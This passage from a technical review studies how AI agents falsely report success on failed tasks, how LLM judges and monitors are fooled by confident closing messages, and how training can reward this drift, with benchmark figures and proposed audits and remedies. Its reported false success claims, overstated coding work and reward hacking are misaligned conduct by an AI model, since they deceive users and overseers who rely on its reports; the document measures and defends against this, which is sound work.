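| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Total | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

An airline customer in this simulation had about a one in ten chance of getting a false report of success. The 45% figure is higher because it is a share of failed runs only, and most runs succeeded.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check what the agent did. This may explain why false success was so rare there, but telecom was the only domain where the customer could do this, and it may differ from the rest in other ways.

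The share of failures that models falsely claimed as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was about 30% to 35% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and near 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. These shares don't show which models mislead users most often, because that also depends on how often each one fails.

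Advani then looked at AppWorld, which simulates personal apps for email, music, payments and shopping. Agents write code that calls the apps. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. The older models in this data were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder. The agents had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

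That share excludes two agent designs that never wrote "fail", as well as runs that stopped without a status. If the remaining agents' 1,042 runs without a status count as failures, the share falls to about half. But these agents wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about seven in ten of those claims were false.

False claims were least common in Amazon tasks, at 65.2% of failures, and most common in Spotify tasks, at 94.5%. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when the task requires a concrete change, such as placing an order. That is somewhat reassuring for purchases, but 65.2% is still high.

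Other kinds of agents still made false reports in later tests. *CodeActionBench* (September 2026) tested one agent built on Astra and two built on Opus models on robot-control tasks. The Astra agent failed 20 of 75 attempts and correctly reported 14 of those failures. One Opus agent failed 38 attempts and correctly reported 14 of them, and the other failed 41 and correctly reported 12. The remaining failures were not all false claims of success, because an attempt could also end before the agent reported anything.

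Coding agents also report tasks as complete when they aren't. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogued false or overstated claims and found that 69.3% of them exaggerated what the work had achieved. This figure is a share of the catalogued claims, so it doesn't measure how often agents make them. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had put the changes in the wrong branch of the project.

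It is unclear how much of this comes from training. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward the appearance of completion, but it did not test this. It cites OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

### What misleads the judges?

Advani gave 295 tau2-bench runs to five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The prompts included a checklist, an instruction to review the run turn by turn, and versions of the run with the closing message or all of the agent's words removed.

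The judges were scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination of judge and prompt was Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was not shown the agent's closing message, at 0.640. The same model scored 0.632 when given the full run and the benchmark's description of the correct actions, so a lack of information about the task does not explain its errors.

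The agent's tone did strongly affect the judges' scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3-70B gave failed runs a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent acknowledged the failure than when it claimed completion. Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge scoring only the outcome would have treated them alike. In another test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of acknowledged failures to confidently report success, leaving the agents' actions unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdicts on 11 of 45 runs.

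The earlier worked example assumed a judge with this bias. Advani's scores show the same bias in real judges, but the scores are not pass rates, so they don't confirm the numbers in that example.

On AppWorld, the judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps. Advani found that they treated longer and more complex sequences as evidence of completion, even when the agent had only read data. The best AUROC was 0.54, but this is a poor measure of how well the judges recognise failure, because every run in the test had failed. It measured how well they separated false successes from acknowledged failures, and a perfect judge of completion would reject both and score about 0.5.

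Simple text classifiers did much better on tau2-bench. They count words and pairs of words and learn from labelled runs which combinations accompany false success. On tasks absent from their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. If people reviewed the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious, the classifier's ranking would catch 72% of false successes and the best judge's would catch 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. The comparison favours the classifiers because they had learned from labelled examples from this benchmark and the judges had not.

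It is also possible that the classifiers merely rediscovered the phrases that had produced the labels. Advani tested this in three ways:

- Removing the 30 most important words and phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001.
- A classifier that never saw the closing message scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one that saw nothing else.
- On AppWorld, where the labels come from a database field and the classifier sees only app calls, it reached 0.95.

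The first two results make it unlikely that the classifiers only matched phrases. But in the first test, and probably in the second, the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, so a classifier could also have learned to recognise tasks that agents often fail. The AppWorld result shows that false success is not a product of the phrase search. However, that classifier separated failed runs that claimed success from failed runs that admitted failure, so it did not have to tell false successes from true ones.

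The classifiers also depended on the vocabulary of their domain. When Advani trained one on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, it recovered to 0.83. The study did not include web agents, so a company would need its own labelled bookings before it could rely on such a classifier.

### Web agents that finish more often but are still wrong

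*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*, another study from June 2026, measured web agents before and after training. The agents had to collect several facts from a website and combine them, such as the members of a conference committee and their roles. The study trained WebExplorer-8B with GRPO, the group-relative method, and then tested it on 150 separate tasks.

| | Before training | After training |
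|---|---|---|
| Gave a final answer | 50.7% | 96.0% |
| Gave a fully correct answer | 22.0% | 33.3% |
| Gave an answer that was not fully correct | 28.7% | 62.7% |

The figures are for the most successful of three mixtures of training tasks. After training, the agent gave 50 fully correct answers instead of 33, but the share of tasks on which it gave a wrong or incomplete answer more than doubled. Before training, many of those tasks had ended without an answer.

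The agent's reward came from a program, not from the agent's own scores. The program compared its answers with verified ones, gave partial credit, and also rewarded correct formatting and productive use of tools. In one run the agent stopped early with a completely wrong answer and still received a reward of 0.8, more than it would have received for giving no answer. Even a reward based on known answers can therefore encourage an agent to finish when it should continue or admit failure.

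Stopping too early also accounted for a larger share of the agent's imperfect runs after training (39%) than before (14%). When asked for every Angry Birds series from 2022 to 2024, the trained agent found two of seven and stopped with more than half of its allowed steps unused. Allowing agents more text and more steps led them to answer more often, but not consistently to answer correctly.

The final correctness figures come from GPT-4.1-mini, which compared the answers with verified ones. The tasks involved finding information, not placing orders, so the increase doesn't predict how many purchases an agent would falsely report after similar training.

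### How far do people agree about success?

All these error rates depend on human labels, and people often disagree about them. Two experts who labelled the same AgentRewardBench run agreed 89.3% of the time. The Browserbase annotators agreed on 79.6% of runs before they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict. A difference of a few points between two judges may therefore reflect whose labels the researchers used.

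Rosset and colleagues also had an expert review 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench annotators had labelled successful. By Microsoft's guidelines, 8 of them were failures. In one, the user wanted the product whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. This figure, too, is a share of labelled successes, not a false positive rate as defined here. If the pattern holds across the benchmark, the judges tested on it passed more failures by the stricter standard than their published precision suggests.

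People can miss the same details as a lenient judge. The Browserbase annotators changed 34 of their outcome labels after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure. One annotator had accepted a run in which the agent searched for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, because the agent had set all the right filters, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the results. In another run, the agent listed plausible services for a UPS location, but they didn't appear on any of the pages.

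Those corrections look justified, but some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the data can't show which changes came from deference. Reading the same reasons raised agreement among the annotators only from 79.6% to 82.5%.

Clearer instructions can help annotators agree. *Emergence WebVoyager* rewrote the WebVoyager benchmark's rules for setting up tasks, handling failures and labelling runs, and its annotators then agreed 95.9% of the time. For a restaurant booking, such rules would have to specify whether a table at 7:15 counts when the user asked for 7:00.

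Programmed checks are sometimes wrong too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong, either because the program had rejected a valid result or because the task was impossible. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier that explores the environment itself passed 28 desktop runs that the benchmark's program had scored as failures. In about 18 of them, the program was wrong and the agent had succeeded.

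The error rate depended on what the program checked. On WebArena, where programs often compare an answer or a web address with the expected one, Dong and colleagues found that 5 of 23 failure verdicts were wrong. On WorkArena, where programs check records and fields in the business software itself, they found no errors in 24 verdicts. They reviewed only runs scored as failures, so their audit doesn't measure how often such a program passes an order or booking that does not exist.

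## How can drift be measured while training goes on?

A team can measure drift most directly by testing its agent after every round of training on tasks where a program can check the result in the site's records. Published error rates don't measure this drift because they describe other agents and other judges. People still need to audit some of the training runs, because an agent may behave differently on the live sites where it trains.

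### Four rates to plot after each round

The test needs tasks that the agent never trains on, set on copies of websites whose databases the team controls. The tasks, prompts and step limits should stay the same in every round, so that a change in the results comes from the agent. The scoring in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* is a good example to follow. For each task, a program lists the changes the agent must make and the data it must leave alone. If the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, a run that also marks a sixth message fails.

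After each round, the team plots apparent success, true success, false success and acknowledged failure, each as a share of all test runs. The table gives invented figures for an agent at the start of training and for two ways training could go.

| Share of test runs | Start | After real learning | After drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apparent success** | 48% | 63% | 63% |
| **True success** | 40% | 62% | 44% |
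| **False success** | 20% | 12% | 50% |
| **Acknowledged failure** | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| Failed without a clear message | 10% | 6% | 3% |

In all three columns, the judge passes 90% of true successes, 45% of false successes, 5% of acknowledged failures and 15% of unclear runs. At these rates, apparent success rises by 15 points with both real learning and drift. Real learning raises true success by 22 points and lowers false success, whereas drift raises true success by only four points and false success by 30.

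Acknowledged failures become less common after real learning as well as after drift, because an agent that succeeds more often has fewer failures to admit. The share of its failures that the agent admits is more informative. It is half at the start, 53% after real learning and 5% after drift.

The size of the test set limits how small a change the plot can detect. With 400 tasks, a true success rate of 44% has a 95% interval of about five points either way, so a rise from 40% to 44% could be chance. A rise in false success from 20% to 50% would be too large to be chance.

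To count false successes, the team must also know what the agent claimed. Searching the closing message for phrases takes little compute and can work fairly well. Advani found that GPT-5, given the same definitions, agreed with a human annotator on 83.5% of runs, less often than the phrase search did. A fixed final status, such as "completed" or "not completed", needs no interpretation, but it helps only if the agent uses both options. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested an agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus on 361 desktop tasks. The agent could declare failure but never did so in about 9,100 model calls, and 64 of its 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success. With such an agent, acknowledged failures are near zero from the start, so the team can't rely on a drop in them as a warning of drift.

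Some of the test sites should also display misleading pages, because an agent that has learned to stop at the first confirmation message could do well on ordinary test sites and still fail on these. In 504 runs of the browser study, the agent received a forged response indicating success while the site's data stayed the same, and 70% of these runs failed. The six agents used Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

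### Why the judge's error rates need a new estimate each round

In the table, the judge's false positive rate is 20% at the start and 19% after real learning. It rises to 41% after drift because the drifted agent produces more of the failures that this judge tends to pass. An error rate measured in an earlier round can therefore be badly wrong for a later one.

The error matters most when a team cannot check the records and tries to correct the judge's score instead. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction that reverses the earlier formula for apparent success:

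$$s = \frac{a - p}{1 - p - n},$$

where $a$ is the apparent success rate, $p$ the false positive rate and $n$ the false negative rate. With the starting rates of 20% and 10%, an apparent success rate of 63% gives a corrected estimate of 61%. That is close to the truth after real learning (62%) but 17 points too high after drift (44%). With the current false positive rate of 41%, the formula gives the right answer for the drifted agent.

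Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of successes and failures changes, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether the answer is correct. Drift breaks that condition, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that it can fail even between two ordinary models. In that study, Mistral Large judged the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. The judge's Youden's index, which is the denominator of the correction, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to the other model could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. The study used written answers, but the same problem could arise between successive versions of a web agent, since they are also different models.

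Even a fresh estimate of the error rates leaves the corrected success rate uncertain. If the team labels 100 successes and 100 failures to estimate the starting error rates, the corrected success rate has a 95% interval of about 7.5 points either way, however many runs the judge scores. Checking the records of 400 test runs directly gives an interval of about five points either way, so the correction is mainly useful where no such check exists.

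If the judge shares the agent's weights, it also changes in every round. The team can isolate that change by saving a set of labelled runs from the first round and scoring them with the current judge. Scoring new labelled runs with the original judge isolates changes in how the agent fails.

The saved set should include failures that look almost right. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) made such cases from successful desktop runs, for example by saving a file in the wrong but similar-looking folder. Their judge wrongly passed 12% of these near-misses and correctly passed 94% of runs with harmless changes, such as a resized window. A booking version could have the right restaurant and time but the wrong Friday. Repeating the same cases each round would detect a change in the judge, but not a new kind of failure by the agent.

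The format of the run records should also stay fixed. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) gave seven judge models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, full and shortened records of the same agent runs. When the shortened record combined several small operations into one, 31% of the verdicts that had been correct became wrong or unusable. When it left out earlier history, the figure was 20%. If training makes runs longer and the logging program starts to shorten their records, the judge's error rates may change for reasons unrelated to drift.

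### Auditing accepted and rejected runs

Test sites cannot cover everything that happens in training on live websites. For runs on live sites, a person can look up the order or reservation in the account the agent used. Checking every run would be too expensive, so the team checks a random sample.

Suppose auditors check 200 runs that the judge accepted in an early round and find that 30 had failed, or 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. In a later round they find 50 failures among 200 accepted runs, or 25%, with an interval of about 20% to 31%. The difference between the rounds is 10 points, with an interval of about 2 to 18, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This difference is the right comparison, even though the intervals for the two rounds overlap slightly.

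If the agent trains by imitating accepted runs, a quarter of its examples are now wrong instead of about one in seven. But the audit doesn't yet show that the judge passes a larger share of failures. The team might have introduced harder tasks, in which case the agent would fail more often and the judge would accept more failures even if its false positive rate hadn't changed.

Auditors must also sample the rejected runs to tell these explanations apart. In the table below, each round has 1,000 runs. Among 200 rejected runs, the auditors find 16 true successes in the early round and 8 in the later one. The two later columns have the same audit percentages but different numbers of accepted runs.

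| | Early round | Later round with drift | Later round with harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the judge accepts | 480 | 600 | 300 |
| Accepted runs that failed | 72 (15%) | 150 (25%) | 75 (25%) |
| Rejected runs that succeeded | 42 (8%) | 16 (4%) | 28 (4%) |
| **True success rate** | 45% | 47% | 25% |
| **False positive rate** | 13% | 28% | 10% |

With drift, the apparent success rate rises by 12 points but the true rate rises by less than two, because the judge's false positive rate (the share of failed runs it passes) more than doubles. That rate falls when the tasks are harder. An audit of accepted runs alone would find 25% of them wrong in both cases.

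The true success rate also includes successful runs that the judge rejected, so counting only the accepted successes would underestimate it. If 40 of the 200 rejected runs in the drift column had succeeded instead of 8, the true rate would be 53%, and much of the apparent gain would be real.

Auditors should not see the judge's verdict or know which round a run came from. Annotators changed many of their labels after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons, and an auditor who expects drift may look harder for mistakes in later rounds. Mixing runs from both rounds and having auditors relabel some old ones would show whether their standards have changed.

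### Tasks that cannot be completed

Impossible tasks can reveal false completions without a judge or a detailed check of the records. If a restaurant has no tables on Friday or a shop has sold its last pair of shoes, any report of a completed booking or purchase is false. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) uses the same reasoning to study coding agents, since a reported success on a task with no valid solution must come from an unintended shortcut.

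Impossible tasks are a sensitive test for drift because the agent can raise its score on them only through false positives. In the earlier worked example, one round of training raised the rate of false claims on an impossible task from 30% to 79%.

*LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) includes impossible tasks on replicas of shopping, used-car, railway and airline sites. Some ask the agent to find a car that has already been sold. The agent passes only if it answers "N/A". Besides claiming success, agents facing an impossible goal may invent buttons that aren't on the page, fill in the wrong fields or skip the step they cannot do, according to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025).

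Teams can also create impossible tasks automatically. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 complete tasks with software tools. They identified the tools that every successful run had used, such as one for payments, and removed them. They then asked nine models to decide, before acting, whether each task was still possible. The share of tasks on which a model wrongly chose to continue ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. An agent that continues may still discover the problem and report it, so these are not rates of false success.

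People reviewed 283 of these tasks and found that about 94% were truly impossible. The other 6% matter for a test of false claims, because an agent might find another way to do the task and report it truthfully. For a booking test, the team should check that no other page offers a table and that the instruction doesn't allow another time. An agent that books 8:00 instead of 7:00 and says so has not claimed to complete the original task.

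An agent could also score perfectly on impossible tasks by refusing everything, so each one needs a matching possible task, such as the same restaurant with one free table. The team should report false claims on the impossible tasks and wrongful refusals on the possible ones. Kumar and colleagues' agent checked for obstacles in a separate step before acting. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones, so an agent can do well on both.

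### Does the agent's stated confidence match its results?

A team can ask the agent how likely it is that each run succeeded. The agent is well calibrated if, among runs that it reports at 90% confidence, about 90% succeed. To measure this, the team groups runs by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate. Expected calibration error is the average gap,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\lvert c_b - s_b\rvert,$$

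where group $b$ has $N_b$ of the $N$ runs, an average confidence of $c_b$ and a true success rate of $s_b$.

Recent studies have measured large gaps between agents' estimated and actual success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated its chance of success.

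| Model | Average stated chance of success | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence about equally for successful and failed work, so it was no better at telling them apart. A simple statistical adjustment of GPT-5.2-Codex's original estimates reduced the error to 0.01. An agent that gives every task a 35% chance of success is perfectly calibrated if it succeeds 35% of the time, but its estimates don't show which runs failed.

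Calibration should therefore be measured alongside how well confidence separates success from failure. AUROC, which measures this separation, ranged from 0.51 to 0.58 for the original reviews, where guessing scores 0.5. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with three ways of asking agents for their confidence, but reported that the estimates were useful for ranking runs.

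The team can measure drift by plotting the gap between the agent's average confidence and its true success rate after each round. A growing gap would mean that confidence is rising faster than performance. The team still needs true outcomes for at least a sample of runs.

Training can improve calibration if it uses true outcomes. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent learned to predict whether it would finish text-based household tasks, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It became good at recognising which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. If a lenient judge supplied the outcomes, the agent would learn to predict the judge's verdict. An agent that was 90% confident could then look well calibrated because the judge passed 90% of its attempts, even if far fewer of the bookings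 existed.

A team with access to the agent's weights can predict success from the agent's internal activity instead of relying on what it says. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, did this with two Qwen models and a DeepSeek model working on command-line, database and Python tasks. It worked better than measures based on the models' output. Self-training changes that internal activity, so the predictor would also need new labelled runs as training continues.

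### How E-valuator turns step scores into alarms

Some judges score a run after every step, for example by estimating the chance that it will succeed. If a team stops any run whose score falls below a fixed limit, each extra step gives a good run another chance to be stopped by accident. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits how often this happens over a whole run.

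The method starts with a few hundred runs for which the team knows both the judge's scores and the true outcomes. With one part of this data, a program learns how the scores of failed runs differ from those of successful ones. For a new run, it calculates

$$M_t = \frac{P(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{success})}.$$

Suppose half of the labelled runs succeeded, and a new run's first five scores suggest a 20% chance of success. The ratio is then 0.8/0.2, or 4, so this sequence of scores is four times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

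The program uses the rest of the labelled data to decide how high the ratio must be to raise an alarm. It records the highest ratio that each successful run reached, then sets the threshold so that few successful runs would exceed it. The team chooses the maximum share that may do so. To be 95% sure that no more than 10% of successful runs will trigger an alarm, the team needs at least 29 successful runs in this part of the data. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm.

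Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored the steps of two tool-using agents, and a specialised model scored the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several sources, they allowed a false alarm rate of up to 40%. E-valuator flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the judge's scores directly flagged 84% of failed runs, but also 60% of successful ones.

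A false alarm here is a successful run that the method flags, the opposite of a judge's false positive, in which a failed run passes. The guarantee limits only false alarms. If a judge gives a false booking the same scores as a real one, the ratio stays near 1 and the method does not flag the run.

The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct and that new successful runs resemble the successful runs in the labelled data. Self-training can break the second assumption in every round. Kumar and colleagues used a similar alarm, based on signs such as repeated actions and unusually long runs. When they replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one, the false alarm rate tripled at the old threshold. A team that uses E-valuator during training would therefore have to collect new labelled runs and reset the threshold as the agent changes.

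### Distance from the starting model and variety of outputs

Training software can also report signs that need no labels. One is how far the agent has moved from the starting model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}{\pi_0(a \mid h)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to the agent's action $a$ after history $h$. The average is over actions the current agent takes.

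A sudden jump in distance is a good reason to inspect some runs, but a large distance alone is not evidence of drift, because an agent must also move away from its starting point to learn useful skills such as using a date picker. An agent can also learn to report false bookings with little overall change. If a run contains 3,000 tokens and the closing message only 30, a complete change in that message affects 1% of the text. Measuring the distance separately for closing messages on failed test runs would make such a change easier to see.

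Falling variety is similarly ambiguous. It can be a serious warning, because the reasoning models that collapsed gave the same answer to every question. But a booking agent may also become less varied because it has found the shortest reliable route through a site. Variety can also stay high while accuracy falls, as in Ding's experiment. An agent that falsely confirms bookings, for example, would still name different restaurants and times.

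Run length has the same problem. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, and token count alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.80. The model's token probabilities added nothing beyond run length. Their alarm caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications but only 22% in browser tasks. It mostly missed runs that ended quickly with a confident but false claim. If training teaches an agent to stop early and report success, its failed runs will become shorter, and a monitor that flags long runs will catch fewer of them.

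## What reduces the drift, and at what cost?

Further training on the same score can make an agent's drift worse, so developers have to change how they score its runs. The cheapest remedies keep a model as the judge and limit the agent's influence over it. Scoring runs from the records of a copied website is more reliable, but it covers only what the copy includes. On a live site, an order page or a card record can confirm that a purchase happened, but someone still has to check that it was the right one.

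### Hiding the agent's claims from the judge

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter agents, UI-TARS and Aguvis, on desktop and phone tasks that GPT-4o had generated. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, saw every screenshot from a run but nothing the agent had written. It gave four verdicts on each run, and the agent received a reward only if all four were "success".

To test this design, they compared several versions of the judge on runs that people had labelled. They then trained UI-TARS with each version and tested the resulting agents on tasks in Chrome, an email program and a video player.

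| What the judge saw | Precision | Share of successful runs it passed | Agent's success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's text, one verdict | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, one verdict | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, four matching verdicts | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

These percentages fit a sample with 47 successful runs. When the judge read the agent's text, it passed 35 successes and 44 failures. With the text hidden, it passed 29 successes and 25 failures, and when four matching verdicts were also required, it passed 24 successes and 15 failures. Each change removed more failures than successes, and the agent trained under the strictest judge did best. Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. The results suggest this too, but they come from three training runs that differ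 by 1.6 points each, with no margins of error.

The strictest judge rejected almost half of the successful runs, needed four model calls per run, and still passed 15 failures for every 24 successes. More votes from the same model would not catch a mistake it makes every time. Hiding the text also makes the judge rely on the screen, and even without the closing message, the best judge in Advani's tests was only modestly better than guessing.

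The agent also became worse at recognising impossible tasks. OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, has 369 tasks, of which 30 are impossible and require the agent to declare failure. Training raised UI-TARS's success rate from 11.3% to 15.8% on the possible tasks, but only from 17.7% to 20.2% overall. These figures imply that the agent correctly declared failure on about 90% of the impossible tasks before training and about 70% afterwards. Part of the drop may come from the agent giving up less readily, which helps on possible tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives made the agent overconfident, and that the judge lacked the knowledge of the software needed to recognise impossible requests.

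The drop occurred even though the training set included some impossible tasks, and it would probably have been larger without them. In the smaller test on three applications, leaving impossible tasks out of training cut the agent's success on them from 41.3% to 22.1%.

*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8B judge model whose only inputs are the instruction and a video of the screen. To train it to reject near misses, the researchers paired recordings of successful runs with instructions that were plausible for the same screens but didn't match what the agent had done. The model judged 84.7% of test runs correctly, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. It could still accept a booking that appears on the page but that the site never saved.

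### Correcting the reward for known error rates

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, by Marta Sumyk and Oleksandr Kosovan, leaves the judge unchanged and adjusts the reward. The agent was UI-TARS, and the judge was Qwen2-VL-7B, which saw only the task and the final screenshot. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their own tasks, 840 for each operating system, to measure the judge's false positive rate $p$ and false negative rate $n$. The training program then replaced each verdict $v$, which is 1 or 0, with

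$$\hat r = \frac{v - p}{1 - p - n}.$$

The correction for an apparent success rate can be applied to the reward for a single run. With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, a run that the scorer passes gets a reward of 1.14, and a run that it rejects gets −0.29. If those rates are right, the average reward is 1 for runs that actually succeeded and 0 for runs that failed.

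The table gives the agents' success rates when each operating system had its own model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on raw verdicts | Trained on corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Agents trained on corrected rewards scored 5.1 points higher on average than agents trained on raw verdicts. On OSWorld, however, training on raw verdicts alone produced 13.5 of the 14.9 points gained.

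The correction probably did not remove the effect of the judge's errors. When the same pair of error rates is used for every run, the formula subtracts one constant from each verdict and divides by another, so every run the judge passes still earns the same reward, whether or not it succeeded. In group-relative training, the change cancels out. The five booking attempts in the earlier example get the same advantages whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.14 and −0.29. Sumyk and Kosovan used a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and acknowledge that shifting and rescaling rewards makes no difference in expectation.

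The correction also doesn't remove the incentive for false claims. The hypothetical judge in the drift table passes 45% of false successes and 5% of acknowledged failures. With that judge, a false success still gets a higher average score (0.36) than an acknowledged failure (−0.21).

Using separate error rates for runs that claim success and runs that admit failure would remove this advantage. In the example, a false positive rate of 45% for claims of success would reduce the average reward for a false claim to zero. Developers would need labelled runs of both kinds, and would need new ones as the agent changed. The denominator would also shrink from 0.7 to 0.45, which would make individual rewards noisier. Sumyk and Kosovan propose a similar extension, with separate rates for each type of task or application.

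The 5.1-point gain could have other explanations. The correction divides by a number below 1, which makes the rewards larger and can act like a higher learning rate. It also makes the reward for a rejected run negative. Because the training program discounts rewards by the length of the run, an early failure can then receive a larger penalty than a late one, whereas with raw verdicts both receive zero. This could discourage the agent from quitting early, which would be a benefit but not a correction of the judge's mistakes.

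The gain could also be due to chance, because the results include no repeated training runs or margins of error. On OSWorld, the models trained on raw and corrected rewards differ by about five of 369 tasks. When one model learned all three operating systems, its average score was only 1.6 points higher with corrected rewards. Training on raw rewards at several learning rates would help show how much of the gain comes from the size of the rewards.

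### Outside reviewers and examples of success

An outside model can also review the training process without changing the score. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with two systems that generate coding or mathematics problems and train on their own solutions. The reviewer, Qwen3-30B-A3B, commented on the problems, the reasoning, the answers and the results of checking them. A summary of its comments went into each system's prompt for the next round.

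The reviewer's clearest benefit was in a test of resistance to reward hacking. One system, R-Zero with an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 61.0% before self-training and 34.1% after it. It scored 73.2% with the reviewer and 43.9% with a fixed set of safety instructions instead. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 41 cases. The reviewer made no difference for the smallest model in the study. With the reviewer, each training step for the 8B model took 19.3 minutes instead of 17.4, and the model's coding score fell by 0.9 points.

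Reviewing the results of the checks mattered most, and removing that review worsened five measures of performance and safety by 14.3% on average. In coding, the reviewer can read what happened when the program ran, but on the web it often has only the pages and the agent's account of them. The reviewer's comments also do not affect the reward, so if the judge accepts a false booking, training would still strengthen the behaviour that produced it.

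In *GSAR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) improved the judge by giving it an example of success. They took the last screenshot of an earlier successful run and marked the parts of the page that showed the task was done, which they call goal-state anchors. On more than 300 phone runs, four judge models were right 77.6% of the time on average without the example and 91.5% with it. The smallest, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved from 64.4% to 90.2%.

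They also trained UI-TARS-7B on 42 phone tasks. Its success rate on the AndroidWorld benchmark rose from 26.7% to 30.2% when a judge with anchors supplied the reward, and to 32.8% when programmed checks did. The judge with anchors produced more than half the gain that programmed checks did, but the difference between the two is three of the benchmark's 116 tasks and could be chance.

This method needs a successful run of each task before training on it can begin. GPT-4o performed most of the tasks, a model filtered out the failures, and people completed some of the hardest tasks. If a false success got through the filter, its last page would become the judge's example of a completed task. Zhang and colleagues also accept only one end state per task, so the judge may reject a valid alternative. Such an example is easiest to reuse when every attempt starts from the same saved state. A live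 shop does not offer this, because its prices and stock change.

### Letting the judge look for itself

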